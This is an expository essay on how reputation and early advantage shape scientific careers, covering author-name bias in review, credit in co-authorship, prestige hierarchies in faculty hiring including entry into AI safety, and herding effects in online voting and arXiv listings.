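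Tomkins and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers who see an author's name may use it as prior information and judge the work better. A reader with ten minutes for a technical paper can't check much of it, and the author's record is some guide to the paper's quality.

The example of the two blind scores shows how such a reader should reason. Suppose that Adler, the famous chemist, and Brandt, the unknown one, belong to groups whose papers average 6 and 4. The best estimate of a paper's quality is

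w × (the reader's impression) + (1 − w) × (the group's average), with w = V/(V + E)

where V is the variance in quality within the group and E is the variance of the error in the reader's impression. If the two variances are equal, w is one half, and a reader whose impression of both papers is 6 should expect 6 from Adler and 5 from Brandt. Someone who only skims the papers has a larger E and should rely more on the names. Someone who studies them for a week should hardly need the names at all.

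The HHMI results fit this account, since status mattered more for papers that were hard to assess. The reviewers of Smith and Inoua's paper are harder to defend. They had the full manuscript, a month to read it and the offer of $50 for a timely review, yet the name changed even their opinion of whether the figures and tables were appropriate, which they could see for themselves. But nobody knows how good the manuscript was, so the experiment cannot show which reviewers judged it most accurately.

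A test of the defence would check whether reviewers who see names are better at picking out good papers. The ICLR study comes closest. Papers that the conference rejected under single-blind review went on to receive more citations than those it rejected under double-blind review, which suggests that reviewers recognised weak papers better without the names. Citations may themselves favour famous authors, but that should have raised the citations of the papers rejected under double-blind review, which probably turned away more famous authors' work. The result is still only weak evidence against the defence, because the two groups of rejected papers came from different years and *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* attributes the improvement to a reduction in biases other than author prestige.

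### Good for the reader, bad for the field

Relying on names can make reviewers' combined judgement worse even if it makes each reviewer more accurate. Suppose that Adler's and Brandt's papers both deserve a 6, and that three reviewers read each paper. Their impressions of each paper average 6, but each reviewer sensibly gives half of the weight to the score they would expect from the name, which is 6 for Adler and 4 for Brandt. The editor averages their reports and gets 6 for Adler and 5 for Brandt.

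Three independent impressions are more reliable than one, however, and together they should get three quarters of the weight. Brandt should therefore have received 5.5 instead of 5. Each reviewer allowed for the name separately, so it had twice the influence it should have. With ten reviewers, Brandt should get about 5.8 but would still get 5. The same thing can happen when a grant panel averages its members' scores. If the reviewers don't know the authors' names, the editor can average their impressions and then take the author's record into account once, if it seems relevant.

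Adler's publication record may also be less informative than it looks. If earlier reviewers favoured his name, some of his publications result from his reputation, and a new reviewer who treats them as independent evidence of ability will favour him again. *The present and future of peer review* notes that small biases can accumulate into large disparities in this way because many people's decisions interact.

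Readers who choose papers by the author's name create a different problem. Suppose a hundred chemists each have time to read one paper, and Adler's has a 60 per cent chance of being good while Brandt's has a 40 per cent chance. Each does best to read Adler's, but if they all do, nobody will find out whether Brandt's is good. If five of them read Brandt's instead, the five together give up one good paper on average, but there is a 40 per cent chance that they find a good one to recommend to the other 95. The field would probably gain, but none of the five has much reason to volunteer, since most of the benefit goes to others.

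Double-blind review does nothing about this second problem, because readers see the authors' names once a paper is published. It can help Brandt get her paper accepted, but readers short of time will still have a good reason to open Adler's first.

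## Who gets the credit for joint work

Suppose Adler, the famous chemist, and Brandt, the newcomer, write a paper together. Readers see one result and two names, and must guess who did what. They may give Adler most of the credit because he is better known, or because he is a man. Or they may value the idea and ignore the computer program that tested it, whoever wrote it. If Brandt wrote the program, any of these reasons could explain why nobody mentions her.

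### The famous co-author

The argument that famous co-authors get too much credit has four premises:

1. People should get credit for a piece of work in proportion to what they contributed to it.
2. On some joint papers, the famous author contributed no more than the others.
3. Readers give the famous author more of the credit for those papers anyway.
4. Nothing else about the famous author's involvement earns the difference.

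If all four premises are true, readers misallocate credit. The laureates' interviews support the second and third, since the laureates knew what they had done on their joint papers. Readers usually don't. They may reasonably guess that the senior author did more, but Brandt still loses credit whenever the guess is wrong. The loss can be permanent. Rossiter observes that prizes and textbooks give the favoured collaborator lasting fame, while the other may be remembered only in a footnote in his biography.

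In *The role of the Matthew effect in science*, the philosopher Michael Strevens rejects the fourth premise and argues that the effect allocates credit fairly. As Heesen (2016) explains Strevens's idea in *Academic superstars*, a famous scientist's name makes a paper more trustworthy, and the scientist earns extra credit for lending it. If 50 chemists would rely on the result with only Brandt's name on the paper, and 80 rely on it because Adler signed too, then Adler's name accounts for 30 of the 80, however little he did in the laboratory.

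This defence depends on Adler having checked the work. If he supplied only money and a signature, the extra 30 chemists are relying on a check that nobody made. If he did check it, he earned credit for vouching for the result, but that doesn't justify readers in forgetting who discovered it. Readers may also trust his name partly because of earlier credit that he didn't deserve.

### Competent stars and lucky ones

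Strevens also assumes that a discovery by a scientist with a record of success deserves more initial trust than one by an unknown. He writes that he does "not need to argue" for this. Heesen thinks the assumption needs an argument, because a scientist can build up such a record by luck.

Heesen shows that modest differences in competence could produce extreme inequality in attention. In his model, researchers run experiments, publish the results and prefer to read the papers that contain the most evidence. If there are two kinds of experiment and enough researchers, a paper reporting five runs of each gets, on average, at least 16 times as many readers as a paper reporting one run of each. A scientist who manages more runs, whether through greater competence or because the equipment happened to work that year, could therefore become a star without any bias among readers.

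Luck can even produce most of the stars. Suppose that every scientist has time for five runs and becomes a star if all five succeed. Each run succeeds half the time for average scientists and 80 per cent of the time for good ones. A good scientist then has a 33 per cent chance of becoming a star, compared with 3 per cent for an average one. But if only one scientist in a hundred is good, a population of 10,000 will include about 33 good stars and 309 average ones. Heesen proves that the proportion of good scientists among the stars can be arbitrarily small if good scientists are rare enough.

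Strevens could reply that he doesn't need most stars to be good. In this example, about one star in ten is good, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of the other scientists, so a star's record still deserves some extra trust. It doesn't deserve much, because a star's next run will succeed about 53 per cent of the time and anyone else's about 50 per cent. No one knows how rare good scientists really are, but if real fields resemble the example, readers who give Adler nearly all the credit give him far more than his record justifies.

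Heesen argues that nobody can tell whether most stars are competent or lucky. He says that comparing their next papers with the next papers by unknowns cannot work as a test, because other scientists would have to judge the papers, and the Matthew effect would bias them towards the stars. His conclusion seems too strong, since judges can assess papers with the names hidden, although they will recognise some of the most famous authors.

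A record might mislead because of fraud as well as luck. In the model in Heesen's later paper, *Cumulative Advantage and the Incentive to Commit Fraud in Science* (2024), the most successful academics are also the most likely to have benefited from fraud.

### Women's share of the credit

Rossiter proposed the name *Matilda effect* for the systematic under-recognition of women's scientific work. The name refers to Matilda Joslyn Gage, a nineteenth-century American suffragist who noticed that the more women worked, the more the men around them profited and the less credit the women got. Rossiter also considered naming it after Harriet Zuckerman, whose interviews Merton had used, but decided that Zuckerman, as a full professor at Columbia, was not obscure enough.

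Several of her cases involve Nobel Prizes. Frieda Robscheit-Robbins worked with the pathologist George Whipple for thirty years and co-wrote nearly all of his publications, but he shared the 1934 prize with two men from other institutions. Whipple gave part of his prize money to her and two other women. Lise Meitner worked with Otto Hahn for decades and realised in 1939 that they had produced nuclear fission, yet Hahn alone received the prize for it. The biochemist Ruth Hubbard did independent research on vision in the 1950s. She married George Wald, who worked on similar problems, and after he won the prize in 1967, people attributed her earlier work to him as well.

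The Matilda effect is hard to separate from the Matthew effect in such cases. Robscheit-Robbins was Whipple's associate, and the prize committee might have overlooked a male associate too. Rossiter's opening example of a forgotten scientist is a man, the physicist Marian Smoluchowski, whom Einstein overshadowed. She also mentions women who were recognized, such as Marie Curie and Maria Goeppert Mayer. Goeppert Mayer shared the 1963 physics prize for work she had done as an unpaid volunteer at the University of Chicago.

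In *Fair Science* (1979), the sociologist Jonathan Cole compared women who had received doctorates in 1957 with men from the same year and field, and concluded that there was no bias against the women. They had published less and received fewer citations, and Cole argued that they therefore deserved their lower academic ranks. According to Rossiter, most critics were unconvinced. One problem is that if laboratories leave women off papers, a short publication list may mean that a woman wasn't credited for work she did.

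In *Women are credited less in science than men*, Ross, Glennon and colleagues (2022) used university payroll records to identify the 128,859 people who had worked on 9,778 research teams, whether or not they were named on a paper. About 21 per cent of the men and 12 per cent of the women were named at least once as an author or as an inventor on a patent. Much of this gap reflects rank, since 20 per cent of the men were faculty members but only 11 per cent of the women. Among graduate students, 21 per cent of the men and 15 per cent of the women were named.

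Ross and colleagues then compared men and women on the same team, adjusting for job title and days worked. Women were 13 per cent less likely than men to be named as authors on any given article from their team, and 58 per cent less likely to be named as inventors on any given patent. In a separate survey of 2,660 scientists, 43 per cent of women and 38 per cent of men said that colleagues had excluded them from authorship.

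Payroll records don't show who contributed to which paper, however. The study counted everyone employed on a team a year before publication as a potential author. The average person's chance of being named on any given article or patent was only about 3 per cent, and most of the people counted for an article had probably done nothing for it. If women more often did work that served the whole laboratory, such as maintaining equipment, some of the gap between women and men reflects which tasks lead to authorship. The gap disappeared among undergraduates and in 4 of the 13 fields for articles. For patents, the original paper reported a statistically significant gap in 5 fields. Ross, Glennon and colleagues (2023) changed this in *Author Correction* to a gap in 8 fields, without claiming that it was significant.

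Other evidence suggests that part of the difference in publications is real. Ribeiro, Sunahara and colleagues (2026), in *Gender shapes the relationship between productivity and journal prestige in science*, studied 6,028 Brazilian researchers who held a prestigious fellowship. Women accounted for 30 per cent of the career years in the data and 31 per cent of the years with exceptionally prestigious journals, but only 14 per cent of the years with exceptionally many papers. Women may have chosen to write fewer, more ambitious papers, which journals treated fairly. But everyone in the data had won the fellowship, so the same pattern could appear if the selectors expected better papers from women. The study doesn't examine how co-authors share credit.

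Heesen offers another reason for caution about claims of bias. Some studies control for competence and still find that men receive more citations than women. But if attention rises much faster than the quality of the work, a statistical model that assumes a linear relationship can leave a gap unexplained even when competence is the cause. Heesen doesn't say this has happened, and he thinks it quite plausible that other characteristics affect citations too.

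Tenure decisions show more directly how people divide credit for joint papers. Sarsons, Gerxhani and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work*, studied academic economists, adjusting for citations, journal rankings, field and other factors. Men were about equally likely to get tenure whether they wrote alone or with others, while women were less likely to get it the more they co-authored. Women who co-author a lot may differ from other women in ways these adjustments miss, so the researchers also ran two experiments that removed such differences, and again found bias in how people assigned credit. Economists often list authors alphabetically, so a tenure committee can't tell from the order who did more, which may leave more room for stereotypes.

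### Writing the code

Some contributions bring little credit, whoever makes them. In *Code Contribution and Credit in Science*, Brown, Slaughter and Weber (2025) linked articles to their software on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and trained a model to match authors with GitHub accounts. In 28.6 per cent of the articles they analysed, at least one code contributor was not an author.

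The omissions in more than a quarter of the articles may not all have been unfair, since a contributor may have written most of the program or corrected a single line. The model also missed about 5 per cent of the true matches in tests, so some of the apparent outsiders may be authors with unfamiliar usernames. About 94 per cent of the articles in the full collection came from Papers with Code, a site that linked machine learning papers to their software, so the findings provide little evidence about laboratory sciences.

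Programmers who do become authors may still be at a disadvantage. Brown and colleagues found that researchers who contributed code more often had a lower *h-index*, the largest number h such that h of a person's papers have at least h citations each, even when compared with researchers who had a similar number of publications, worked in the same broad field and usually held the same position on the author list. But this gap could partly reflect age, since junior researchers may do more of the coding, and their papers tend to be newer and have had less time to collect citations. Each additional coding author on a paper was associated with about 4 per cent more citations, but this difference was no longer significant after adjusting for field, type of article and free access.

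### The order of the names

An author list reduces many kinds of work to a sequence of names. Some fields put the person who did the most first. Others use an order that doesn't depend on contribution, such as alphabetical order in economics or, in many biological sciences, putting the senior author last. Handfield and Zollman (2025), in *The Evolution of Scientific Credit*, use two mathematical models to study how such norms arise and how they affect collaboration.

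In the first model, a junior and a senior researcher, Brandt and Adler, each propose a rule for whose name goes first before they start work: either the larger contributor's or always Brandt's. The collaboration fails only if Brandt insists on always going first and Adler insists on ordering by contribution. They then publish separately and lose the extra value of working together. If they publish together, readers estimate each person's contribution from the order of the names, the rule they think is in use and what they expect of the two authors. Over time, researchers adopt the proposals that have earned people like them more credit.

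Either rule can become standard in a field, and the outcome depends partly on who adapts faster. If readers expect senior researchers to contribute more, seniors lose more when a collaboration fails. They therefore learn more quickly to accept the junior-first rule, which never blocks a collaboration. Juniors have less to lose, so they adapt more slowly and end up listed first. Evolutionary theorists call this the Red King effect, because the side that adapts more slowly does better.

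Handfield and Zollman then add a Matthew effect, a small probability that readers give the senior author all the credit regardless of the order. This makes joint work more valuable to Adler, so he gives way on the order even faster, and the field is more likely to settle on listing senior authors last. The bias in his favour may help explain a custom that seems modest. If the Matthew effect is so strong that Adler always gets all the credit, Brandt gains nothing from working with him. She will use any disagreement about the order to end the collaboration, and Adler can prevent this only by always letting her be listed first.

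In the second model, the field already has a norm, and the authors know exactly what each contributed before they decide whether to publish together. Suppose their separate papers would be worth 1 in total and a joint paper 1.05. If Brandt always goes first and readers expect her to do 40 per cent of the work, she gets 0.40 × 1.05 = 0.42 in credit, whatever she actually did. She will refuse to publish jointly if she did more than 42 per cent of the work.

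Ordering by contribution lets Brandt show that she did more than Adler, but it can give the second author too little credit when the two contribute nearly equally. If readers assume that second authors usually do 30 per cent of the work, Brandt would get a credit of only 0.315 for doing 45 per cent. On average, ordering by contribution still prevents fewer valuable collaborations. The exceptions are mostly cases where readers expect very unequal contributions and working together adds a good deal.

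The second model has no Matthew effect. Handfield and Zollman say that a small one would shift the results without changing the overall conclusions, but the shift can change Brandt's decision. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that readers give Adler all the credit, the figure used in the main examples of the first model. Under the junior-first rule, Brandt's expected credit falls from 0.42 to 0.399, slightly less than the 0.40 she would get for publishing her expected share alone. She would then refuse even if she had done exactly what everyone expected. In general, this happens when the probability of a Matthew effect is greater than g/(1 + g), where g is the proportion of value that collaboration adds.

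A doctoral student in Adler's laboratory may be unable to publish her part of the work elsewhere. If she can't, the joint paper will still appear, and she will get less credit for it.

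## Prestige in academic hiring

When Brandt applies for a professorship, the hiring committee sees her publications and the name of the university that awarded her doctorate. If the name helps her get a job at a leading department, she may have more students and better equipment there, and so write more papers. Later committees will see a stronger record and may attribute it to her ability. To find out how much of the success of people at prestigious universities arises this way, researchers first need a measure of prestige, which they can get from hiring data.

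### Ranking universities by their hires

In *Systematic inequality and hierarchy in faculty hiring networks*, Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore (2015) treated each hire as an arrow from the university that trained a person to the one that employs them. They looked for the ranking with the fewest arrows from a lower-ranked university to a higher-ranked one. The method assumes that departments prefer to hire from places they consider at least as good as themselves.

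Suppose that four universities have made ten hires from one another:

| Trained at | Employed at A | Employed at B | Employed at C | Employed at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | – | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | – | 2 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |

A and B have hired from each other, so at least one arrow between them must point upward. Ranking A above B keeps this to one arrow instead of three. B, C and D form a loop, because C hired from B, D hired from C, and B hired from D. At least one arrow in the loop must also point up, and choosing the single arrow from D to B keeps the number lowest. The minimum is therefore two upward arrows, or 20 per cent of moves, and of the 24 possible orders only A, B, C, D achieves it.

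del Castillo, Meyers and Chen (2018), in *A Social Network Analysis of the ORIE faculty hiring Network*, give the method as a formula. If Y_ij is the number of people trained at university i and employed at j, and π_i is the rank of university i, with 1 the highest, the best ranking minimises

S = Σ Y_ij × sign(π_i − π_j)

An upward hire adds 1 to S, a downward hire subtracts 1, and a hire of the university's own graduate leaves S unchanged. In the example, S is 2 − 8 = −6.

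A ranking based on so few hires can change with a single hire. If B had hired a second graduate of D instead of its third graduate of A, four orders would tie at three upward arrows. D would come last in one and first in another.

Real hiring data can also be sparse. Among the 83 American departments of operations research and industrial engineering that del Castillo and colleagues studied, only about 11 per cent of the possible hiring links existed. Two departments may never have hired from each other because the lower-ranked one doesn't try to recruit from the higher, because they are equals with few vacancies, or because one of them is new. These cases look the same in the data. A ranking based on hiring would be especially uncertain in a young research field, where most employers are new.

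### How steep the hierarchy is

Clauset and colleagues applied their method to computer science, business and history. A quarter of the institutions had trained between 71 and 86 per cent of the tenure-track faculty, the professors who have permanent posts or are on track for one. According to The Daily Princetonian's *Ph.D. candidates at elite schools have advantage in academic job market* (2015), only 9 to 14 per cent moved to a university ranked above the one that had trained them. The data cover only people who had found faculty jobs, though the newspaper calls them job applicants, so the figure isn't an applicant's chance of moving up.

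Wapman, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, extended the analysis to 295,089 faculty at 368 American universities between 2011 and 2020. About a fifth of universities had trained 80 per cent of the faculty with American doctorates. Five of them (Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin–Madison and Stanford) had trained 13.8 per cent. Depending on the field, between 5 and 23 per cent of faculty worked at a more prestigious university than the one that had trained them. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because Wapman and colleagues used a different ranking method, SpringRank, which models each hire as a spring that pulls the employer to one step below the university that trained the person. Both sets nevertheless support the same conclusion.

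Upward moves would be rare even if committees ignored prestige. Suppose the top fifth of universities train 80 per cent of all faculty but have 40 per cent of the jobs, and departments hire at random. Then 48 per cent of faculty would move down from the top group to the rest, and only 8 per cent would move up.

Wapman and colleagues tested whether differences in how many people each university trains and hires could explain the hierarchy. They shuffled each field's hires at random a thousand times while keeping those numbers fixed. In 94 of 107 fields, the real hierarchy was significantly steeper than the shuffled ones, so unequal numbers don't fully explain it. The test may still understate the role of prestige, because it keeps fixed the large differences in how many graduates universities place, and a preference for famous names may have helped cause those differences.

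The inequality also grows after hiring. Faculty from universities that train few professors were nearly twice as likely to leave the profession in any given year. In every field, the universities' shares were more unequal among established faculty than among new hires. Wapman and colleagues could not tell why people left, because their data do not distinguish between retirement, dismissal and moves to industry.

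A rule much like Price's for citations can reproduce several features of these hierarchies. In the best-fitting model from *The Dynamics of Faculty Hiring Networks* (2021), a university's chance of placing its next graduate is proportional to the number of graduates it has already placed anywhere. Universities in such a model rarely change position. As with citations, a good fit can't rule out lasting differences in quality.

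### Selection of better researchers

*Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks* (Way, Larremore and Clauset, 2016) found that candidates' publication records and the prestige of their doctoral university relative to the hiring university most directly affected where they got jobs. Prestigious departments may simply hire the most promising people, but Farrell, in *Academia is not a meritocracy*, quotes the 2015 study by Clauset and colleagues as finding "a specific and significant preference for hiring faculty with prestigious doctorates", beyond differences in productivity.

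*Merit and placement in the American faculty hierarchy* (Shott, 2022) found that archaeology faculty in American doctoral and master's programmes had similar publication output around the time of their first job. Gaps appeared only over longer careers, although very few people had moved to a higher-ranked programme in the meantime.

Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, found that computer scientists hired by higher-ranked departments had published slightly more in the five years before they were hired, with 0.28 more papers for every ten places in the ranking. The middle of the top fifth of the 205 departments is about 164 places above the middle of the bottom fifth, which implies a gap of between four and five papers before hiring. In the five years after hiring, the gap between the top and bottom fifths was 17 papers.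 If the earlier gap had merely persisted, selection on past output could therefore account for roughly a quarter of the later one.

These comparisons leave out everyone who failed to get a job. Suppose committees require five papers from graduates of famous universities and eight from everyone else. The new professors from obscure universities will then have longer publication lists, even if graduates of famous universities publish more on average. Similar records among the people who got jobs therefore can't show that the candidates were equally good, or that committees treated them equally. Paper counts also don't measure quality, which a committee may have judged correctly.

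Committees may instead rely on the prestige of journals, which gives early success another way to help a career. Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Success in Science*, surveyed more than 10,000 scientists in Poland about what counts as academic success. Publishing in top international journals was the answer most closely tied to the others, including citations and international collaboration, while becoming a full professor was peripheral. The survey covers what scientists value, which may not match what committees reward.

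Kwiek and Roszka's study of top journals cites work by Kraus and colleagues on 100 prominent researchers. In the first five years of their careers, 95 of them had worked at a top-25 university, published in a top-five journal, published mostly in high-impact journals, or written with someone already prominent. Without a comparison group, the work can't show how many researchers had the same start and never became prominent, so it is weaker evidence that an early start matters than the figure of 95 suggests.

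### Better working conditions

To separate the effects of training and workplace, Way and colleagues matched pairs of computer scientists on traits such as age, gender and subfield. One comparison paired people who worked at similarly prestigious universities but had trained at different ones. Those with the more prestigious doctorates did not publish significantly more in the first five years.

The other comparison paired people who had similar training and similar records before hiring, but one of them had a job at a more prestigious university. Over the next five years, that person on average published 5.1 more papers and received 344 more citations. However, the person in the more prestigious job published more in only 57 per cent of the pairs. The median difference in citations was 112, so a few very successful people pulled up the average.

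Way and colleagues conclude that the workplace itself makes people more productive. They also found little evidence that prestigious departments publish more because they demand more papers or dismiss people who write too few. Only 39 per cent of early-career faculty moved closer to their new department's typical output than to their own earlier output, and departments at all levels of prestige lost people at similar rates. Past success that leads to a prestigious job therefore leads to further success, whether it came from ability or luck.

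Matching can't rule out that committees noticed something missing from the data, such as a strong letter of recommendation or an unfinished project. Way and colleagues reply that such promise should usually have shown in earlier publications. That is a reasonable answer for most candidates, but a publication list leaves out unfinished work, including the most promising.

Extra help from students and postdoctoral researchers could explain why the workplace matters. Zhang, Wapman and colleagues examined 78,802 faculty in 25 disciplines in *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (2022). They separated papers that professors wrote with members of their own research groups from their other papers. Professors averaged 1.92 papers a year in the 12 disciplines where they normally publish with their groups, compared with 1.05 in the other disciplines. Without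 the group papers, the averages were almost the same, at 0.74 and 0.78.

In the disciplines with research groups, the most prestigious tenth of institutions had on average 4.2 times as many funded students and postdocs per professor as the least prestigious tenth. Yet group members at prestigious universities published hardly more than those elsewhere. If this holds when universities change the size of their groups, moving a funded post from a famous university to an obscure one would barely change the total number of papers, though it might affect their quality. The professor at the famous university would lose a contributor to papers that carry the professor's name.

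Labour explains only part of the difference in productivity. With each step up a ten-step scale of prestige, professors published about 0.06 more papers a year with their groups and 0.04 more without them, so papers without group members made up about two fifths of the increase. Professors at prestigious universities may also have lighter teaching loads or better colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues also compared professors who changed universities mid-career. Three to four years after the move, those who had gone somewhere with more funded labour had, on average, 0.9 more group members than those who had gone somewhere with less. This is better evidence than a comparison of different universities, but professors who planned to expand their groups may have looked for jobs that let them do so. The comparison measures only group size, so the link to output depends on the other analyses.

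### Ideas that travel with people

The Way study found another advantage that working conditions can't easily explain. Among people in similarly prestigious jobs, those with more prestigious doctorates received 301 more citations in their first five years, although they didn't publish significantly more papers. Readers may have favoured graduates of prestigious universities, or the papers may have been better. Former fellow students, now professors elsewhere, may also have been spreading the same ideas.

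In the example of the four universities, A has placed four graduates elsewhere and D only one. If each graduate has a 50 per cent chance of bringing an idea to the new department, an idea from A has a 94 per cent chance of reaching at least one other university, compared with 50 per cent for an idea from D. The idea from D may be just as good, but D has fewer graduates elsewhere who could teach it.

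Records of 5,032 computer science faculty and the titles of about 200,000 publications show that hiring carries ideas between departments for five popular research topics. Simulations in which ideas spread like infections along the same hiring network suggest that ideas from prestigious universities spread faster and further than ideas of similar quality from elsewhere.

The records are stronger evidence than the simulations, which assume that ideas spread through hiring. Researchers also learn from papers, conferences and the internet, and a good idea from D might spread that way without anyone changing jobs. Placement probably matters most for methods that are hard to learn from a paper and for new topics that few people know how to teach.

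### Entry into AI safety

Universities make only some of the decisions about who gets research positions in AI safety. Many researchers work at AI companies, and some enter the field through fellowships and mentorship programmes. One prominent programme, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), selects applicants and pairs them with experienced researchers who supervise their projects. Like a prestigious doctorate, a place on such a programme can bring advice, contacts, a name that employers recognise, and sometimes computing power.

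A high placement rate would not show how much a programme helps. Suppose a programme admits 100 people and 80 of them get jobs in AI safety. If 75 of the 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place also do, the programme has probably made little difference to whether people enter the field. If only 30 do, it has probably made a large difference. Even then, the help might have come from the training or from the programme's name, and separating the two would require evidence about what participants learned.

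Counting upward arrows would not work well either. A programme that trains people but rarely employs researchers has almost no arrows pointing towards it, so this method would rank it at or near the top regardless of its quality. Wapman and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking a university in a field only if it had hired at least one person from another ranked university or from its own graduates.

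A full hiring dataset would record who got each research job in the field, where they trained and which programmes they attended. A programme's list of alumni can't replace it, partly because the list doesn't give the size of the field. Two hundred alumni in research jobs would be most of a field of 300 people but a tenth of a field of 2,000, and the size of AI safety depends on where its boundary is drawn, which is disputed. The list also wouldn't show how many people found jobs without any programme, or whether employers would have hired the alumni without the programme.

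The dataset would also help show whether mentorship programmes widen entry to the field or repeat the sorting that universities have done. A mentor who has worked with Brandt for months knows far more about her ability than a committee reading her application, and can recommend her even if nobody has heard of her university. But she has to get into the programme first. If mentors choose applicants partly by their universities, and employers then count both the degree and the programme in a candidate's favour, the university's name helps the candidate twice.

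## Early votes and the online ranking of research

Brandt can reach readers without a famous university or a place on a programme if she posts her work online. AI safety researchers often do this on forums where readers' votes help decide which posts appear at the top of the page. A few early votes could therefore give her post a lasting lead or bury it.

This could happen in two ways. *Herding* occurs when people follow earlier visible judgements instead of judging independently, as when a reader sees that Adler's post has 40 points and thinks better of it. A *position effect* occurs when people read an item because it is high on the page. A reader who ignores scores may still open Adler's post because it comes first, and vote for it without ever opening Brandt's. Most sites put popular items at the top, so the two effects usually occur together. But hiding the scores would prevent only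 herding, and shuffling the order would prevent only position effects.

### Eight versions of one music market

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The experimenters randomly divided the rest among eight "worlds" and also showed them how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. If a song did well in one world and badly in another, the difference couldn't be due to its quality.

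Salganik and colleagues compared song downloads in eight separate groups that saw download counts with downloads among people who saw no counts. Downloads were more unequal in all eight groups, and different songs succeeded in different groups. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the people who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly in the other groups and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

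Salganik and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment. In the first, each participant saw the songs in a random order, so popular songs had no advantage of position, and the extra inequality is good evidence of herding. In the second, the most downloaded songs came first, and success became more unequal and less predictable. Salganik and colleagues attribute this to stronger social influence, but people may also have listened to the top songs simply because they were at the top. The comparison can't show how much of the change came from position.

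In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the experimenters showed participants download counts that reversed the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the best songs eventually recovered. If research works the same way, an outstanding paper may recover from a low early ranking while a fairly good one does not. Readers may rely on other people's votes even more with research, since judging a song takes three minutes but checking a technical argument can take days.

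### One random vote

In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested how much a single vote matters. Over five months, they randomly gave 101,281 new comments on a news site an upvote, a downvote or no vote. The first reader to see a comment was 32 per cent more likely to upvote it if it had the added upvote. This can't be because the added upvote drew more readers, since the figure covers only the first reader's vote. Comments given an upvote ended with ratings 25 per cent higher on average.

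UPI (2013) reported that the comments received 308,515 ratings from readers, or about three per comment. One added vote was therefore a large share of a typical comment's total. It would probably matter much less on a post with hundreds of votes.

Added downvotes had no such lasting effect. Comments that received one got more downvotes from readers than untouched comments did, but also more upvotes, and the final ratings of the two groups did not differ significantly. Muchnik and colleagues concluded that users were correcting ratings they thought unfair. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, they also found that an added vote of either kind made people more likely to rate a comment, and people on this site generally preferred to vote up.

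Other sites may not correct downvotes so well. The computer scientists Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger ran a similar experiment on the discussion site Reddit, described in Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*. Every two minutes for five months, they picked the newest post and randomly voted it up, down or not at all. An upvote raised a post's final score by about 11 per cent on average, and a downvote lowered it by about 5 per cent. Reddit ranks posts by votes, so some of the downvoted posts may have dropped out of sight before other users could offset the downvote.

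Academic reviewers seem to herd less when they have already committed to an opinion. Ivan Stelmakh and colleagues ran a randomized trial at the machine learning conference ICML, where reviewers submit their own reviews before discussing a paper. They tried to have the most positive reviewer open the discussion of some papers and the most negative open the discussion of others. If reviewers followed whoever spoke first, the conference should have accepted more of the papers with a positive opener, but Stelmakh and colleagues found no evidence that it did. This is compatible with the voting experiments, because the reviewers had read the paper and written down a judgement, while a forum reader usually sees a post's score before reading it.

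### How much a head start is worth

van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014), in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, gave people arbitrary early success on four websites. On Kickstarter, where the public funds projects, they donated to 100 of 200 new projects that had no donors yet. Of the projects they left alone, 39 per cent went on to attract a donor, compared with 70 per cent of those that received the gift. On Epinions, a review site, they randomly rated some good new reviews "very helpful". After two weeks, these reviews had 14.9 further positive ratings on average, compared with 11.4 for the others.

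They then varied the size of the gift. Healy (2014) reports in *Success breeds success up to a point* that 32 per cent of projects given nothing went on to attract a donor, compared with 74 per cent of those given one donation and 87 per cent of those given four. The first donation therefore added 42 percentage points, while the next three together added only 13, an increase that was not statistically significant. van de Rijt and colleagues concluded that cumulative advantage alone may not produce extreme inequality.

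Part of this levelling off occurs because the share of projects with at least one donor can't exceed 100 per cent. But if donors arrive independently and all the projects are equally attractive, the three percentages imply averages of about 0.4, 1.3 and 2.0 further donors per project, so the first donation still has a far larger effect than any of the next three.

The effect can also be weak from the start. A dozen added signatures made no significant difference to petitions on Change.org. In a larger experiment with 400 petitions, described in *Success breeds success in collective political behavior*, petitions with more added signatures attracted more new ones, but the effect was small.

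### First on the list

Researchers have measured position effects on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before peer review. Each weekday, arXiv announces the new papers in a field, roughly in the order it received them. A paper that arrives just after the afternoon deadline appears at the top of the next day's list. The order matters for only a day, because the archive doesn't show it afterward.

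Haque and Ginsparg (2009) studied 23,165 astrophysics papers from 2002 to 2004. The median number of citations was 83 per cent higher for papers listed first than for papers further down. Much of this difference came from self-selection rather than position, because many authors timed their submissions to reach the top and tended to do this with better papers. Papers submitted within ten minutes of the deadline had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for those submitted more than half an hour after it.

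To isolate the effect of position, Haque and Ginsparg looked at papers that had reached the top of the list by accident, because few authors had submitted early that day. Those in first place had a median number of citations 44 per cent higher than papers lower down. In two areas of particle physics, the median was 38 and 71 per cent higher. These papers also had about 50 per cent more downloads in their first days or weeks than papers lower on the list, so probably more people read them, a few cited them, and those citations attracted others.

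Two things could make these estimates too high. An author who submitted 40 minutes after the deadline may still have been aiming for the top, and accidental winners probably appeared more often on quiet days, when fewer papers competed for the top. Extra readers also don't always lead to citations. Haque and Ginsparg mention a trial in which researchers made randomly chosen journal articles free to read. Those articles got more downloads than the others, but a year later they were no more likely to have been cited.

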